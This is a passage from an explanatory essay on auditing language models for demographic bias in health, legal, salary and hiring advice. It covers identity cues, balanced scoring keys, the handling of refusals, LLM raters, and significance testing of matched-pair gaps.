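The correlation of 0.49 for dialect may overstate the disagreement. Each question had one dialect version but 100 Black names from each list, so averaging removed far more random variation from the name results. However, all the correlations are biased upward, because every shift is measured from the same answer without a cue, and random variation in that answer makes the shifts look more alike.

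To compare groups in the second test, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, and did the same for women and men. The outcome was either the share of "Yes" answers or the recommended salary. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios that any cue produced, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Question and model | Black / White | Female / male |
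|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.985 to 1.001 |
| Health, Llama 3.1 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 0.977 to 1.007 |
| Health, OLMo 2 | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.994 to 1.007 |
| Legal, GPT-5.2 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.989 to 1.019 |
| Legal, Llama 3.1 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.990 to 1.032 |
| Legal, OLMo 2 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 1.003 to 1.046 |
| Salary, GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.999 to 1.007 |
| Salary, Llama 3.1 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.976 to 1.007 |
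| Salary, OLMo 2 | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.976 to 1.004 |

At least two cues gave opposite results for race, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap, in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to get about 4 percent fewer "Yes" answers than White users when tested with one cue, and 2 percent more with another.

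Many of the other reversals are slight. The definition requires the ratios for two cues to differ from each other, but it does not require each to differ from 1. GPT-5.2's salary advice counts as a reversal on race with ratios from 0.999 to 1.018, which range from practically no difference to a small one. Only three of the eight reversals on race and two of the eight on gender have ratios at least 1 percent below parity for one cue and at least 1 percent above it for another.

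Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how often an audit with a single cue would mislead. For each task and model, they used the majority conclusion across cues as the reference. The conclusion from a single cue differed from the reference in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. They describe this as the share of audits that would get the direction wrong, which is too strong because "no difference" was one of the three possible conclusions. An audit that found no difference counted as wrong if most cues showed one, so the share pointing in the opposite direction is probably smaller. The majority conclusion is also not necessarily correct. Three of the seven or eight cues in each vote were name lists, which gave almost identical results, and this helps explain why results from names seldom differed from the majority.

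### What the models inferred

One possible reason for the disagreement is that a model may not connect a cue with the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by showing each model the same prompts and asking whether the user was Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

| Identity cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
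|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Conversation, PRISM | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.23 |
| Conversation, Community Alignment | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The two small models answered "White" for almost every prompt without a cue, whereas GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". The instructions may have lowered the figures for the weaker cues, because they told a model that was unsure between Black and White to choose whichever was more plausible given language patterns in the US population. This favours the larger group. The guess a model gives when asked may also not match whatever influenced its advice.

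The researchers then tested whether these guesses predicted the advice. In simplified form, their regression was

answer = question effect + a × (inferred Black) + b × (cued Black) + c × (reading grade) + error.

The question effect means that the regression compares answers to the same question. The reading grade measures the length of sentences and words. For Llama 3.1, inferring that the user was Black was associated with a salary $427 higher than inferring that the user was White, while a Black cue itself added $164. For GPT-5.2, the differences were $1,239 and $238. Inferred race had no significant effect on GPT-5.2's health and legal answers.

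When a cue signals race only weakly, an audit underestimates the effect of perceived race on a model's advice. Suppose a model recommends $1,000 more to users it classifies as Black, but classifies only one in ten users with names like Tyrone as Black and none with names like Greg. The average gap between the two groups of names would then be only $100.

The regression does not prove that inferred race caused the differences, because the researchers assigned the cues but not the models' guesses, which depended on the text. Prompts with explicit statements are overrepresented among those a model classed as Black, so inferred race partly reflects the kind of cue. With further controls for length, vocabulary, tone and politeness, Llama's legal effect fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.4. GPT-5.2's salary effect rose to $1,475 but was not statistically significant in that analysis.

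A cue can also change the advice without any sign that the model has inferred race. OLMo 2 never classified a dialect prompt as coming from a Black user, yet its dialect disparities were the largest of any model. For dialect prompts, it gave 4 to 8 percent more "Yes" answers on health and law and recommended salaries 8 percent lower. The wording itself must have had an effect. Reading grade predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, though the regressions explained little of the variation (under 5 percent for Llama 3.1).

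Other work from 2026 mostly also finds that the choice of cue changes the conclusion. Weeber and colleagues found that significant differences under real conversations matched those under another cue in only two of nine cases. The correlations between their six cues, 0.91 to 0.96, look much higher than those of Tonneau and colleagues, but they correlated the answers themselves, and two cues will agree closely if some questions get a "Yes" more often than others. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that models seldom infer the group from a conversation. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, did better on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency, than it would have by always guessing the most common group. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found opposite patterns of refusals and tone for explicit statements and dialect, although their dialect prompts also used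 much more slang than the standard ones.

The studies behind this agreement are not fully independent. Weeber, Neplenbroek and Tonneau all used questions from Kearney and colleagues and conversations from PRISM, and Neplenbroek was a lead author of two of the three papers.

### Realistic cues or clean labels

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each, and checking what else each cue signals. Weeber and colleagues also recommend several cues. The alternative is to state the group explicitly, which changes little else. Two of the three models in the larger audit also almost always recognised explicit statements. If an explicit statement makes no difference to the advice, the auditor can rule out that the model missed the cue. With names, a finding of no disparity might mean only that the model did not associate Tyrone with any race.

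An explicit statement of the person's group may exaggerate a disparity if the model treats it as a request for tailored advice. It may also hide one if the model has been trained to be careful when a prompt mentions race, as Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest. Such statements are somewhat less artificial when a chatbot stores notes, since it may keep a fact that a user mentioned months earlier.

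Realistic cues are closer to what users experience, and the measurement should include the effects of some features that come with them, such as conversation topic. If younger users get lower salary figures because they talk more about job hunting, they are still worse off. Matching the conversations on topic would hide this disparity from the audit without fixing it in the product. The provider still needs to know the cause, because making salary advice less sensitive to earlier topics is a different fix from making it less sensitive to age.

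An audit of advice should take its main estimates from realistic cues and use explicit statements to check whether the model responds to the group when the group is clear. Names in stored notes are a good starting point because they occur in real use and leave the question's wording unchanged. Dialect and conversation cues need extra comparisons, such as with misspelled Standard English or with other conversations on the same topic, before an auditor can attribute a disparity to race. An average over all the cues would be hard to interpret because it would depend on how many name lists the auditor included.

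## Coding answers as favourable or unfavourable

A scoring key separates favourable from unfavourable replies to yes-or-no questions by listing the favourable answer to each one. The favourable answer is "Yes" for the New Hampshire worker with unpaid overtime and "No" for a tenant who asks whether the landlord can evict them without notice.

An answer key can produce a disparity by itself if "Yes" is the favourable answer to many more questions than "No", or the reverse. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to group A 60 percent of the time and to group B 70 percent of the time, whatever the question. Group B gets more "Yes" answers both when "Yes" helps and when it hurts, so the model does not favour either group. The result of an audit with ten tenant questions would still depend on how many of them have "Yes" as the favourable answer.

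| Questions where "Yes" is favourable | Group A, favourable answers | Group B, favourable answers | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56% | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62% | 6 points |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50% | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50% | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44% | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 38% | −6 points |

If d is the difference between the groups' "Yes" rates and k is the share of questions where "Yes" is favourable, the false disparity is (2k − 1)d. It disappears only when k is one half, so the favourable answers in a key should be split evenly between "Yes" and "No".

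### Why "Yes" and "No" are not neutral

The wording of a question can change how often models answer "No". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts. When the questions offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void", GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times. When Braun reworded them as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clause was valid, GPT-4o gave the equivalent answer, "No", 2,145 times. The other four models also gave the negative answer more often to the yes-or-no questions. German and Polish questions showed no consistent pattern.

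Braun's counts fit better with a tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains than with his own conclusion, that the models lean towards the word "No" whatever it means. He bases that conclusion on the models also often answering "No" to questions such as "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", but he compared those answers with answers to the neutral question that had the opposite meaning. A "No" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o gave answers with that meaning 1,476 times, down from 2,129 in the neutral version, and the count fell for all five models. The distinction matters little for an advice audit, since either tendency would add "No" answers to a plain question about a landlord.

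A model's lean towards "Yes" cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's, provided the lean is equally strong for every group. It distorts the comparison if it varies with the identity cue, which may happen in practice. In the comparison of cues by Tonneau and colleagues, the small model OLMo 2 gave more "Yes" answers to dialect prompts on both health and law. This could reflect more favourable advice in both fields or just a stronger lean towards "Yes".

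A balanced key, in which "Yes" is the favourable answer to half the questions and "No" to the other half, can separate a real tendency to favour group B from a tendency to say "Yes" to group B more often. Let b be the first tendency and d the second, both in percentage points, and assume that they add up. The gap in favourable answers is then b + d on questions where "Yes" is favourable and b − d on questions where "No" is. The average of the two gaps is b, and half their difference is d. An auditor should report the gap for each half of the key as well as the average.

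One way to balance a key is to write a reversed version of every question. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) did this for the 70 decisions of Tamkin and colleagues, whose original scoring always treated "yes" as favourable. They used a language model to rewrite each prompt with the opposite framing, which doubled the set to 18,900 prompts, and counted "no" as favourable in the negative versions. Both halves cover the same situations, so a difference between them can't come from their topics. However, the rewriting could introduce other changes of wording, as happened when a model filled the gaps in the original prompts.

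Lim and colleagues also compared positive and negative questions in BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions describe two people from different groups and ask which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. Across eight small open models, measured bias was on average twice as large on the negative questions. A score above zero means that the answers follow the stereotype. On disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.1 on negative questions and −13.3 on positive ones, so a single score for both kinds of question would hide the reversal.

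### When being chosen is good or bad

The same problem arises when a model chooses between people. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) audited decisions rather than advice, asking 20 models to choose between a male and a female candidate. Being picked was good for the candidate in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other 12, such as a layoff or an eviction. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped, and the models made about 24,000 choices for each type of outcome.

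The models picked women in 56.4 percent of choices where being selected was good and 48.7 percent where it was bad, so women avoided 51.3 percent of the bad outcomes. Averaged across the two kinds of choice, women got the better outcome 53.9 percent of the time, 3.9 points above an even split. If the audit had included only choices where being selected was good, the difference would have been 6.4 points.

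That calculation treats the two sets of scenarios as comparable, but they are not reversed versions of each other. The smaller gap in the unfavourable set could come from its subjects, which include school fights, police suspects and relationship disputes. In that set, only the relationship dispute showed a significant gender difference, with the models blaming men more often.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. In the favourable scenarios, the models picked the first candidate 57.2 percent of the time. This did not distort the gender result, because swapping the labels put each gender first equally often. Always listing the man first would have mixed the effects of order and gender.

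### Who should write the key

An auditor who writes the key after seeing the replies can, even unintentionally, choose a coding that creates or removes a disparity. The model under test should not write the key, because the same mistake about what helps people could then affect both its answers and the scoring.

A housing lawyer is more likely than a computer scientist to know whether advice to withhold rent helps a tenant. People who have been in the asker's position may know about drawbacks that the lawyer overlooks, such as a landlord's hostility afterwards. Ideally, at least two people would code every question separately, and the auditor would publish how often they agreed.

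Rozado sorted the scenarios by how people generally view the outcome, and a few labels are debatable. Selection for relocation counts as unfavourable, though some employees want to move. Priority in medical triage counts as favourable, but patients usually get it because they appear sicker. Each set has only 12 scenarios, so one debatable label affects about 8 percent of that set's choices.

### Outcomes whose value is disputed

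Some outcomes are hard to label even for an expert. Advice to ask for a higher salary can be unfavourable, because a candidate who asks for too much may lose the offer. In a hypothetical case, an employer has a 90 percent chance of accepting a request for $100,000 and an 80 percent chance of accepting one for $110,000, and otherwise withdraws the offer. The expected pay is $90,000 for the lower request and $88,000 for the higher one. Advising the higher request would be better only if its chance of acceptance were above about 82 percent.

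Health advice can also be hard to code as favourable or unfavourable. If a model advises more women than men to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss, women may be getting more careful attention, or they may be losing a day's pay and paying for an appointment they do not need. The coding depends on the symptom, since more referrals are easier to call favourable for chest pain than for a mild cold.

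A pleasant answer to a legal question may be false. A tenant who hears that an eviction notice is invalid may ignore it and miss the deadline for responding in court. The New Hampshire worker may pay a lawyer to pursue an overtime claim that fails because the job is exempt.

It is safest to describe a disputed outcome neutrally. For example, the auditor can report that women were referred 5 percentage points more often without saying whether this helped them. If the audit needs a single favourable rate across many questions, the auditor can calculate it under each plausible key. If the disparity changes sign between two reasonable keys, the auditor cannot conclude from it which group the model favoured.

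### Benefit and accuracy

An auditor can also code answers as correct or incorrect. This avoids calling a false reassurance favourable. However, the auditor needs a verified answer to every question, and accuracy can be equal for two groups even when the errors harm only one of them.

The following invented audit contains 100 legal questions, and in 50 of them the person has a valid claim. "Yes" means the model tells the person they have a valid claim.

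| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on the 50 valid claims | 30 | 50 |
| "Yes" on the 50 invalid claims | 0 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 80% | 80% |
| "Yes" answers overall | 30% | 70% |

Coding by accuracy shows no disparity, although the model misses 20 of group A's valid claims and none of group B's. Coding by benefit shows a disparity of 40 points, but it counts the 20 incorrect "Yes" answers given to group B as favourable. Benefit rates can also be equal when accuracy differs. If each group hears "Yes" 50 times, but group B hears it only about valid claims and group A hears it about 25 valid and 25 invalid ones, accuracy is 100 percent for B and 50 percent for A.

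The clearest report gives two error rates for each group: the share of valid claims that the model missed and the share of invalid claims that it endorsed. In an audit with matched pairs, both groups ask exactly the same questions, so the true answer is "yes" equally often for each group. The audit therefore avoids a mathematical restriction that Rozado notes, which is that an imperfect system can't equalise certain error measures across groups that differ in how often the true answer is "yes".

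Coding answers by accuracy works for questions with settled answers, such as whether a state caps security deposits, but not for questions on which experts disagree. For those, the auditor must either use a benefit key, like the one for the legal questions from Oxford, or report the difference without calling it favourable or unfavourable.

Some audits combine accuracy with a third approach, which counts any change as a fault. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on medical exam questions with and without a statement of the patient's gender or ethnicity. GPT-4.1 answered 71.1 percent correctly without an identity cue and did better with ten of the 11 cues, by up to 2.7 points. Claude 4 did worse with all 11, by up to 2.0 points. GPT-4.1 got a fairness score of 0.36 and Claude 4 got 0.81, because the measure counts the size of each change but not its direction.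 The score is a reasonable measure of consistency, but a reader could easily take GPT-4.1's lower score to mean that its answers harmed patients more.

### Numbers, grades and ranks

Yes-or-no outcomes are easy to code, but much advice comes as a number or a degree. For salaries, the auditor has to choose whether to measure gaps in dollars or percentages. A gap of $5,000 is 10 percent of a $50,000 salary and 2.5 percent of a $200,000 one, so in a dollar average, the same percentage gap counts for more in a well-paid job. Comparing the logarithms of the salaries counts equal percentage gaps equally.

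Graded outcomes need more care because reducing them to two categories can reverse the result. In this invented example, a model sorts patients into three levels.

| Advice | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Care for yourself at home | 20% | 30% |
| See a doctor | 60% | 40% |
| Go to an emergency department | 20% | 30% |

If the auditor codes any professional care as favourable, group A has the higher favourable rate, 80 percent to 70 percent. If only emergency care counts as favourable, group B has the higher rate, 30 percent to 20 percent. If the auditor numbers the levels of care 1 to 3 and takes the average, both groups score 2.0. Reporting the share of answers at each level keeps the result from depending on this choice and takes only a few more lines.

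Average scores can obscure a difference between groups. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out* (Botelho and Wang, 2026) also tested decisions, in this case about startup funding. GPT evaluated pitches that were identical except for the founder's name. Over 26,000 evaluations, the model did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It ranked them last less often, but it did not rank them first more often.

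The coding should follow the rank that decides the outcome, which is first place if only the winner gets funding. Average rank can improve without changing a founder's chance of winning. Suppose five equally good pitches each have a 20 percent chance of every rank. If one founder's chance of coming last falls to 10 percent and the chance of coming fourth rises to 30 percent, the founder's average rank improves from 3.0 to 2.9, but the chance of funding stays at 20 percent.

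In further experiments, Botelho and Wang had GPT judge pitches alongside a second opinion that simulated human bias. GPT corrected bias more readily when it was openly based on identity than when it was presented as neutral business criticism, and the corrections were limited. They interpret the results as "symbolic compliance", where a model suppresses overt discrimination without changing how it evaluates. The pattern of ranks fits that interpretation but doesn't establish what inside the model caused it. For instance, a tendency to avoid extreme ranks for certain names would also reduce last places without adding first places.

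### Refusals, hedges and unreadable replies

Even when the instructions allow only one word, some replies do not fit the format. Braun processed 38,010 replies to questions with two named options. Of these, 92.4 percent contained just one of the options, and another 7.5 percent began with the option and continued with further text. The other 67 replies began differently, and most of them gave the answer at the end, after a warning that it depended on additional context.

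A program that reads only the first word would discard such replies, which include the most cautious answers. If a model adds more warnings for one group, discarding these replies removes part of the difference that the audit is meant to detect.

Refusals can differ much more between groups. In the HALF evaluation, Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 2,200 requests for film recommendations, and 99.4 percent of the refusals involved users described as minors. The fairness measure was the overlap between the films recommended with and without the identity cue. For minors it fell to 0.001 (where 1 is complete overlap), because a refusal produces an empty list, which overlaps with nothing. Mekky and colleagues attribute such scores to safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but acknowledge that refusing one group more often is a form of discrimination.

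The tests handled missing answers inconsistently. In the mental health and film tests, refusals lowered the fairness score. The legal test excluded answers that named articles outside the permitted list, to keep formatting errors out of the results. Each choice is defensible, but the difference makes the two scores hard to compare.

How an auditor codes refusals can change the measured disparity. Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of group A's requests and 1 percent of group B's, and in each group 80 percent of the answers it does give are favourable. If the auditor drops the refusals, the disparity is zero. If the auditor counts them as unfavourable, the favourable rates are 76.0 percent for A and 79.2 percent for B, a disparity of 3.2 percentage points.

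Unreadable replies are different because the person may have received useful advice that the auditor's program failed to interpret. If the missing replies in the same example were unreadable, the true favourable rate would lie between 76.0 and 81.0 percent for A and between 79.2 and 80.2 percent for B, so B could be anywhere from 1.8 points behind A to 4.2 points ahead. When very few replies are missing, the bounds are narrow enough to ignore. Rozado dropped 17 invalid replies out of 24,000 in the favourable gender scenarios, too few to move the result by a tenth of a point.

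For each group, an audit should therefore report the refusal rate, the share of unreadable replies and the favourable rate among the remaining replies. A low disparity alone is a poor target because, as Eloundou and colleagues point out, a chatbot that never responds has no name bias.

Auditors also need written rules for coding hedged answers and ranges. "Probably, but it depends on whether you are paid by the hour" may be the best answer to the overtime question if the scenario leaves out how the worker is paid. The auditor can record the answer's direction and firmness separately, since coding it as a plain "Yes" would omit the condition and coding it as a refusal would omit the advice.

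The midpoint is a natural way to code a recommended salary range, but it leaves out the range's width. Ranges of $90,000 to $110,000 and $98,000 to $102,000 have the same midpoint, but the second gives the user much clearer guidance. A negotiator may also anchor on the top figure. The auditor should choose the main measure in advance and record both ends of the range.

### Rating free text

Most real advice runs to several paragraphs, so a yes-or-no key can't score it. In OpenAI's 2024 study of first-person fairness, Eloundou and colleagues used one language model to compare the replies of another. The models they used are now old, but their method is still one of the most fully described ways of auditing free text.

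The study used 1.1 million real prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote between late 2023 and early January 2024. The prompts covered 66 common tasks, including career advice, medical advice and drafting legal documents. The study included only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote afterwards. Six OpenAI models then answered the prompts, with users given names associated with different genders and races.

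GPT-4o rated each pair of replies. It judged whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite assignment would be, or whether neither would be. In an earlier version, the researchers told GPT-4o which group received each reply. It labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first reply.

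The final score was the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed pairs, so that random variation cancels out. In random English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for all six models. The net rate was highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate GPT-4o mini's replies on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and found no significant differences by gender or race.

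These figures depend on how accurate GPT-4o's ratings are. To check the ratings, the researchers showed samples of public prompts and replies to people recruited online, including 50 pairs for gender. For each racial comparison, half of the human raters came from each of the two groups being compared. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating, and the share of pairs where the two pointed in the same direction.

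| Stereotype | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The share pointing in the same direction is a rough measure, because the sign means little when a rating is close to zero. The correlations still show that the gender results are much more trustworthy than those for Hispanic users. Eloundou and colleagues tried raters from other companies and found that agreement was not substantially better overall, but Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison, twice GPT-4o's. An auditor may need to test several raters for each group instead of choosing one for the whole audit.

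A stereotype score can also miss differences that a scoring key would record. Suppose a model tells Greg the deadline for a wage claim but leaves it out of its reply to Tyrone. The omission could cost Tyrone the money, but a rater looking for stereotypes might see only a minor difference. An auditor could catch it with a checklist that records whether each reply to the overtime question names the state labor department, gives the deadline and suggests keeping a record of hours. This turns the free text into several yes-or-no outcomes that a lawyer can check.

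### Differences in tone

Two people can get the same recommendation in different tones. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) examined this in career advice. They wrote 30 requests and put a statement of identity before each, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Combining age, gender and nationality gave eight identities. They tested a GPT-4 version from early 2024 and Llama 3.1 70B, generating one reply from each model for every combination of request and identity.

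Neither model refused any request. The researchers measured tone by counting words from fixed lists, including 18 hedging markers such as "might" and "could", and by using a standard program to score how positive the text was. GPT-4 used 0.40 hedging markers per 100 words for older women born in the United States and 0.73 for younger men born there. Llama's replies were less positive for older immigrant women (0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1) than for younger immigrant men (0.75).

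The evidence for unequal tone is weak. The replies were about 150 words long, so the hedging gap is roughly one extra word in every two replies. For each model, the researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures, for a total of 224 tests across the models. About 11 of these would fall below the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The researchers did not correct for this, and they describe the results as exploratory.

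The word lists also don't distinguish between different uses of the same word. "You could lead a project" is a suggestion and may express no doubt. Each reply had to include example phrases for the user to say to other people, so "Could we discuss my role?" would count as hedging towards the user. Even with perfect counts, it would be unclear whether more caution is favourable, since it may discourage a capable person or stop someone from resigning too soon. People reading the replies without knowing the users' identities could judge whether the advice seemed less confident, which is closer to what matters than a word count.

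### Weighting by severity

The HALF framework gives more weight to tests of uses where errors are more harmful, because a wrong answer about a film does less harm than a wrong answer about chest pain. It sorts nine uses of language models into three levels of harm. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3, education, recommendation and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. If s is a model's fairness score on a test and w is the test's weight, the overall score is 100 × Σws / Σw.

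Mekky and colleagues justify the levels by asking whether the harm can be undone, whether it falls on vulnerable people and how quickly it occurs. They acknowledge that the levels and the ratio of 3:2:1 are value judgements. The low weight for general chatbots would be a poor fit for an audit of advice, since people ask the same chatbot for recipes and for medical or legal advice. The framework assigns specialised medical or legal chatbots to a higher level, and an auditor of advice could do the same for individual medical or legal questions.

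The paper reports that the weights change the ranking of models considerably, but that finding relies on a column of unweighted scores that does not match the test scores beside it. The table compares that column with the simple average of each model's 12 test scores.

| Model | Unweighted, as reported | Average of the 12 scores | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
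| o4-mini | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 56.6 | 57.9 |

With the recalculated averages, weighting moves o4-mini ahead of GPT-4.1-mini and swaps the two lowest-ranked of the eight models. The rest keep their places. GPT-4.1's apparent fall of nearly 13 points shrinks to 1 point. Half of the 12 tests were in the most severe level, so tripling their weight could have only a limited effect on the result.

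Weights matter more when a model does well on minor questions and badly on serious ones. Even then, a reader could not tell from a single weighted score whether the disparity was in eviction advice or film recommendations. Publishing the result for each subject first lets a tenants' association and a hospital weight the same data differently.

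## Telling a disparity from noise and from effects of the test

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 matched pairs of legal questions. In 905 pairs, both people get the same coded answer. In 60, only the person from group A gets the favourable answer, and in 35, only the person from group B does. The disparity is (60 − 35)/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points in favour of group A.

A gap like this could be chance, because a model's answers vary at random. McNemar's test measures how surprising it is. The test ignores the 905 pairs with matching answers and compares the split of the other 95 with the tosses of a fair coin. If b pairs favour only group A and c favour only group B, the statistic, in the version that Gao and colleagues used for hiring decisions, is

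(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here the statistic equals 24²/95, or about 6.1. If the model treated the groups alike, chance would produce a value at least this large about 1.4 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.014), below the usual threshold of 5 percent.

The size of a gap alone isn't enough to tell whether it is noise. Splits of 25 to 0 and 260 to 235 would also give gaps of 2.5 points, but p would be far below 0.001 for the first and about 0.28 for the second. The more often answers differ within pairs for any reason, the harder it is to detect a lean towards one group.

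Making more comparisons raises the chance of mistaking noise for a disparity. An auditor who tests five models on four contrasts between groups makes 20 comparisons. If no disparity exists anywhere and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below the 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each result needs a p-value below 0.0025. The worked example has a p-value of 0.014, so it is not significant after this correction.

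The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. The auditor sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i/20. The result of 0.014 would pass if it were the sixth smallest, with a limit of 0.015, but would exceed its limit of 0.0025 if it were the smallest. Under either correction, the count has to include comparisons the auditor ran but did not report.

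### Repeated names and questions

McNemar's test assumes that the 1,000 pairs are independent. But audits reuse materials, so the pairs might come from 50 questions, each asked with 20 pairs of names. If something specific to the eviction question makes the model lean towards group A, all 20 pairs for that question will tend to lean the same way.

If the results of pairs that share a question are correlated, the variance of the gap is larger by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per question and ρ is the correlation. In the worked example, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in the gap) is 0.97 points if the pairs are independent. With m = 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, it rises to 1.65 points, and p rises from 0.014 to about 0.13.

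Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this problem in tests of accuracy. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. One remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their pairs, when estimating the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. The correction does not always matter; when Gao and colleagues resampled whole job postings, none of their main conclusions changed.

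Collecting more answers to the same questions helps only up to a point. Miller gives the variance of an average score as

(V + W/K)/n,

where n is the number of questions, K the number of answers to each, V the variance between questions and W the average variance among answers to one question. If W is twice V, as in Miller's example, collecting two answers instead of one cuts the variance by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because V remains. Reducing V/n takes more questions.

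A mixed-effects model, a type of regression, can allow for shared questions and shared names at once. In a simple version for ratings,

rating = average + group effect + question effect + name effect + error.

The regression estimates the group effect directly. It treats the question and name effects as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. If ratings differ a lot between names within the same group, the estimate of the group effect is less certain, no matter how many times the auditor used each name. This regression assumes that the group effect is the same for every question. If group A does better on eviction questions but worse on unpaid wages, the regression needs an extra term (a random slope) that lets the group effect vary by question.

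The choice of rating model and its instructions is another source of error in audits of free text. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that included such choices. Collecting more replies narrows the reported confidence interval without removing this error, so the interval misses the true value more often.

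### Scattered changes and a consistent tilt

Some audits report how often changing the name changes the answer, but this rate doesn't measure disparity. Suppose one model changes its answer in 200 of 1,000 pairs, with 100 changes in each direction, and another changes its answer in 20 pairs, always in favour of group A. The first model has no overall disparity, and the second has a disparity of 2 percentage points. To estimate how many changes are random, the auditor can send the same prompt twice under the same name. This is necessary even at temperature zero. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, sent one open model three identical requests at that setting and got two different decisions.

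Morla and colleagues audited decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave each applicant's profile six names, one for each combination of three races and two genders, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In an earlier draft, they divided this gap by the typical difference between two runs of the same prompt, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are further apart on average than two random scores, by a factor of about 2.25 if the noise is normally distributed, so noise alone would have produced nearly the whole ratio.

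The corrected analysis compares the spread across the six names with the spread that noise alone would produce across six runs. It also tests whether the groups differ consistently across profiles by shuffling the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counting how often the group averages are at least as far apart as in the real data.

The two methods flagged different combinations of model, task and prompt style. Of 34 combinations, four showed a tilt that remained after correction, although their spreads were no wider than noise. All four were in hiring, and in each, White men's names had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. Two other combinations had spreads wider than noise but no consistent order among the groups. An audit that measured only the spread would have reported those two and missed the four tilts. The direction of the tilts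 is tentative because the hiring test had only 24 profiles and three of the four models came from one company.

### When rating and ranking disagree

The format of a question can also affect which group a model seems to favour. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge fictional appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals against each other, and divided $10,000 among them. The claimants' names signalled race and gender. The table compares each group with White claimants, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses. Positive numbers mean the models favoured that group over White claimants.

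| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The same models therefore favoured Asian claimants in one format and penalised them in the other. For the other two groups, the reversal is less clear or absent. All these effects are much smaller than the effect of why the person needed money. When dividing the $10,000, models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused it by their own choice.

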